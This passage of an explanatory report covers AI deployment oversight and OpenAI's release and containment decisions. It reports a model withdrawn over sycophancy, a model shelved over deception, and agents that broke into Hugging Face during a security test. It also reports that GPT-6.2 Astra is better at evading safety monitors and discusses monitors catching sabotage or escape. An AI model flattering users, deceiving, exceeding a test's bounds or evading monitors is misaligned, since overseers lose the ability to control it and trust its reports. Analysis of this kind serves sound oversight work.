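As adopted, the Act applied these duties to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A buyer should check which date applies to a particular product. Until then, the buyer can ask for the same information in the contract.

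### Which view practice resembles

Deployers mostly act on the view that any output might be wrong and that systems should survive any error. The teams in Pan and colleagues' study made agents reliable mainly by designing the surrounding system to keep runs short, limit access and have people approve the results. They also confined agents to narrow tasks, but usually because those tasks were easy to control, and without knowing in detail where the model fails.

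OpenAI's release decisions are closer to the view that measured outcomes are enough. It released GPT-4o because its measured results were good, and withdrew it when it behaved badly in use. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results, and released GPT-6.2 Astra with results mostly similar to its predecessor's. Alex John London would ask for stronger evidence than this. OpenAI did not require an explanation of the failures before release in any of the three cases.

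OpenAI's actions have differed from its promises in some places. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was consistent with its later promise to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. Whether OpenAI kept that promise with GPT-6.2 Astra is less clear, because it promised to weigh such problems, not to stop every model that has them. OpenAI did keep its promise to tell users about known limitations.

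Containment is a larger gap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, then set out two layers of defence for models with advanced hacking abilities: a very high standard of alignment, and safeguards that quickly detect and contain misaligned actions. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, is better than its predecessor at evading some of the monitors that the second layer may need. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects them to lose much of their value soon.

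Deployers may also oversee their AI models less closely than they report. Surveys record only what people say they do or plan to do. In Anthropic's data on its customers' agents, humans were less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. Even a person who approves an agent's work may miss its errors, as the doctors in the CORA trial often did.
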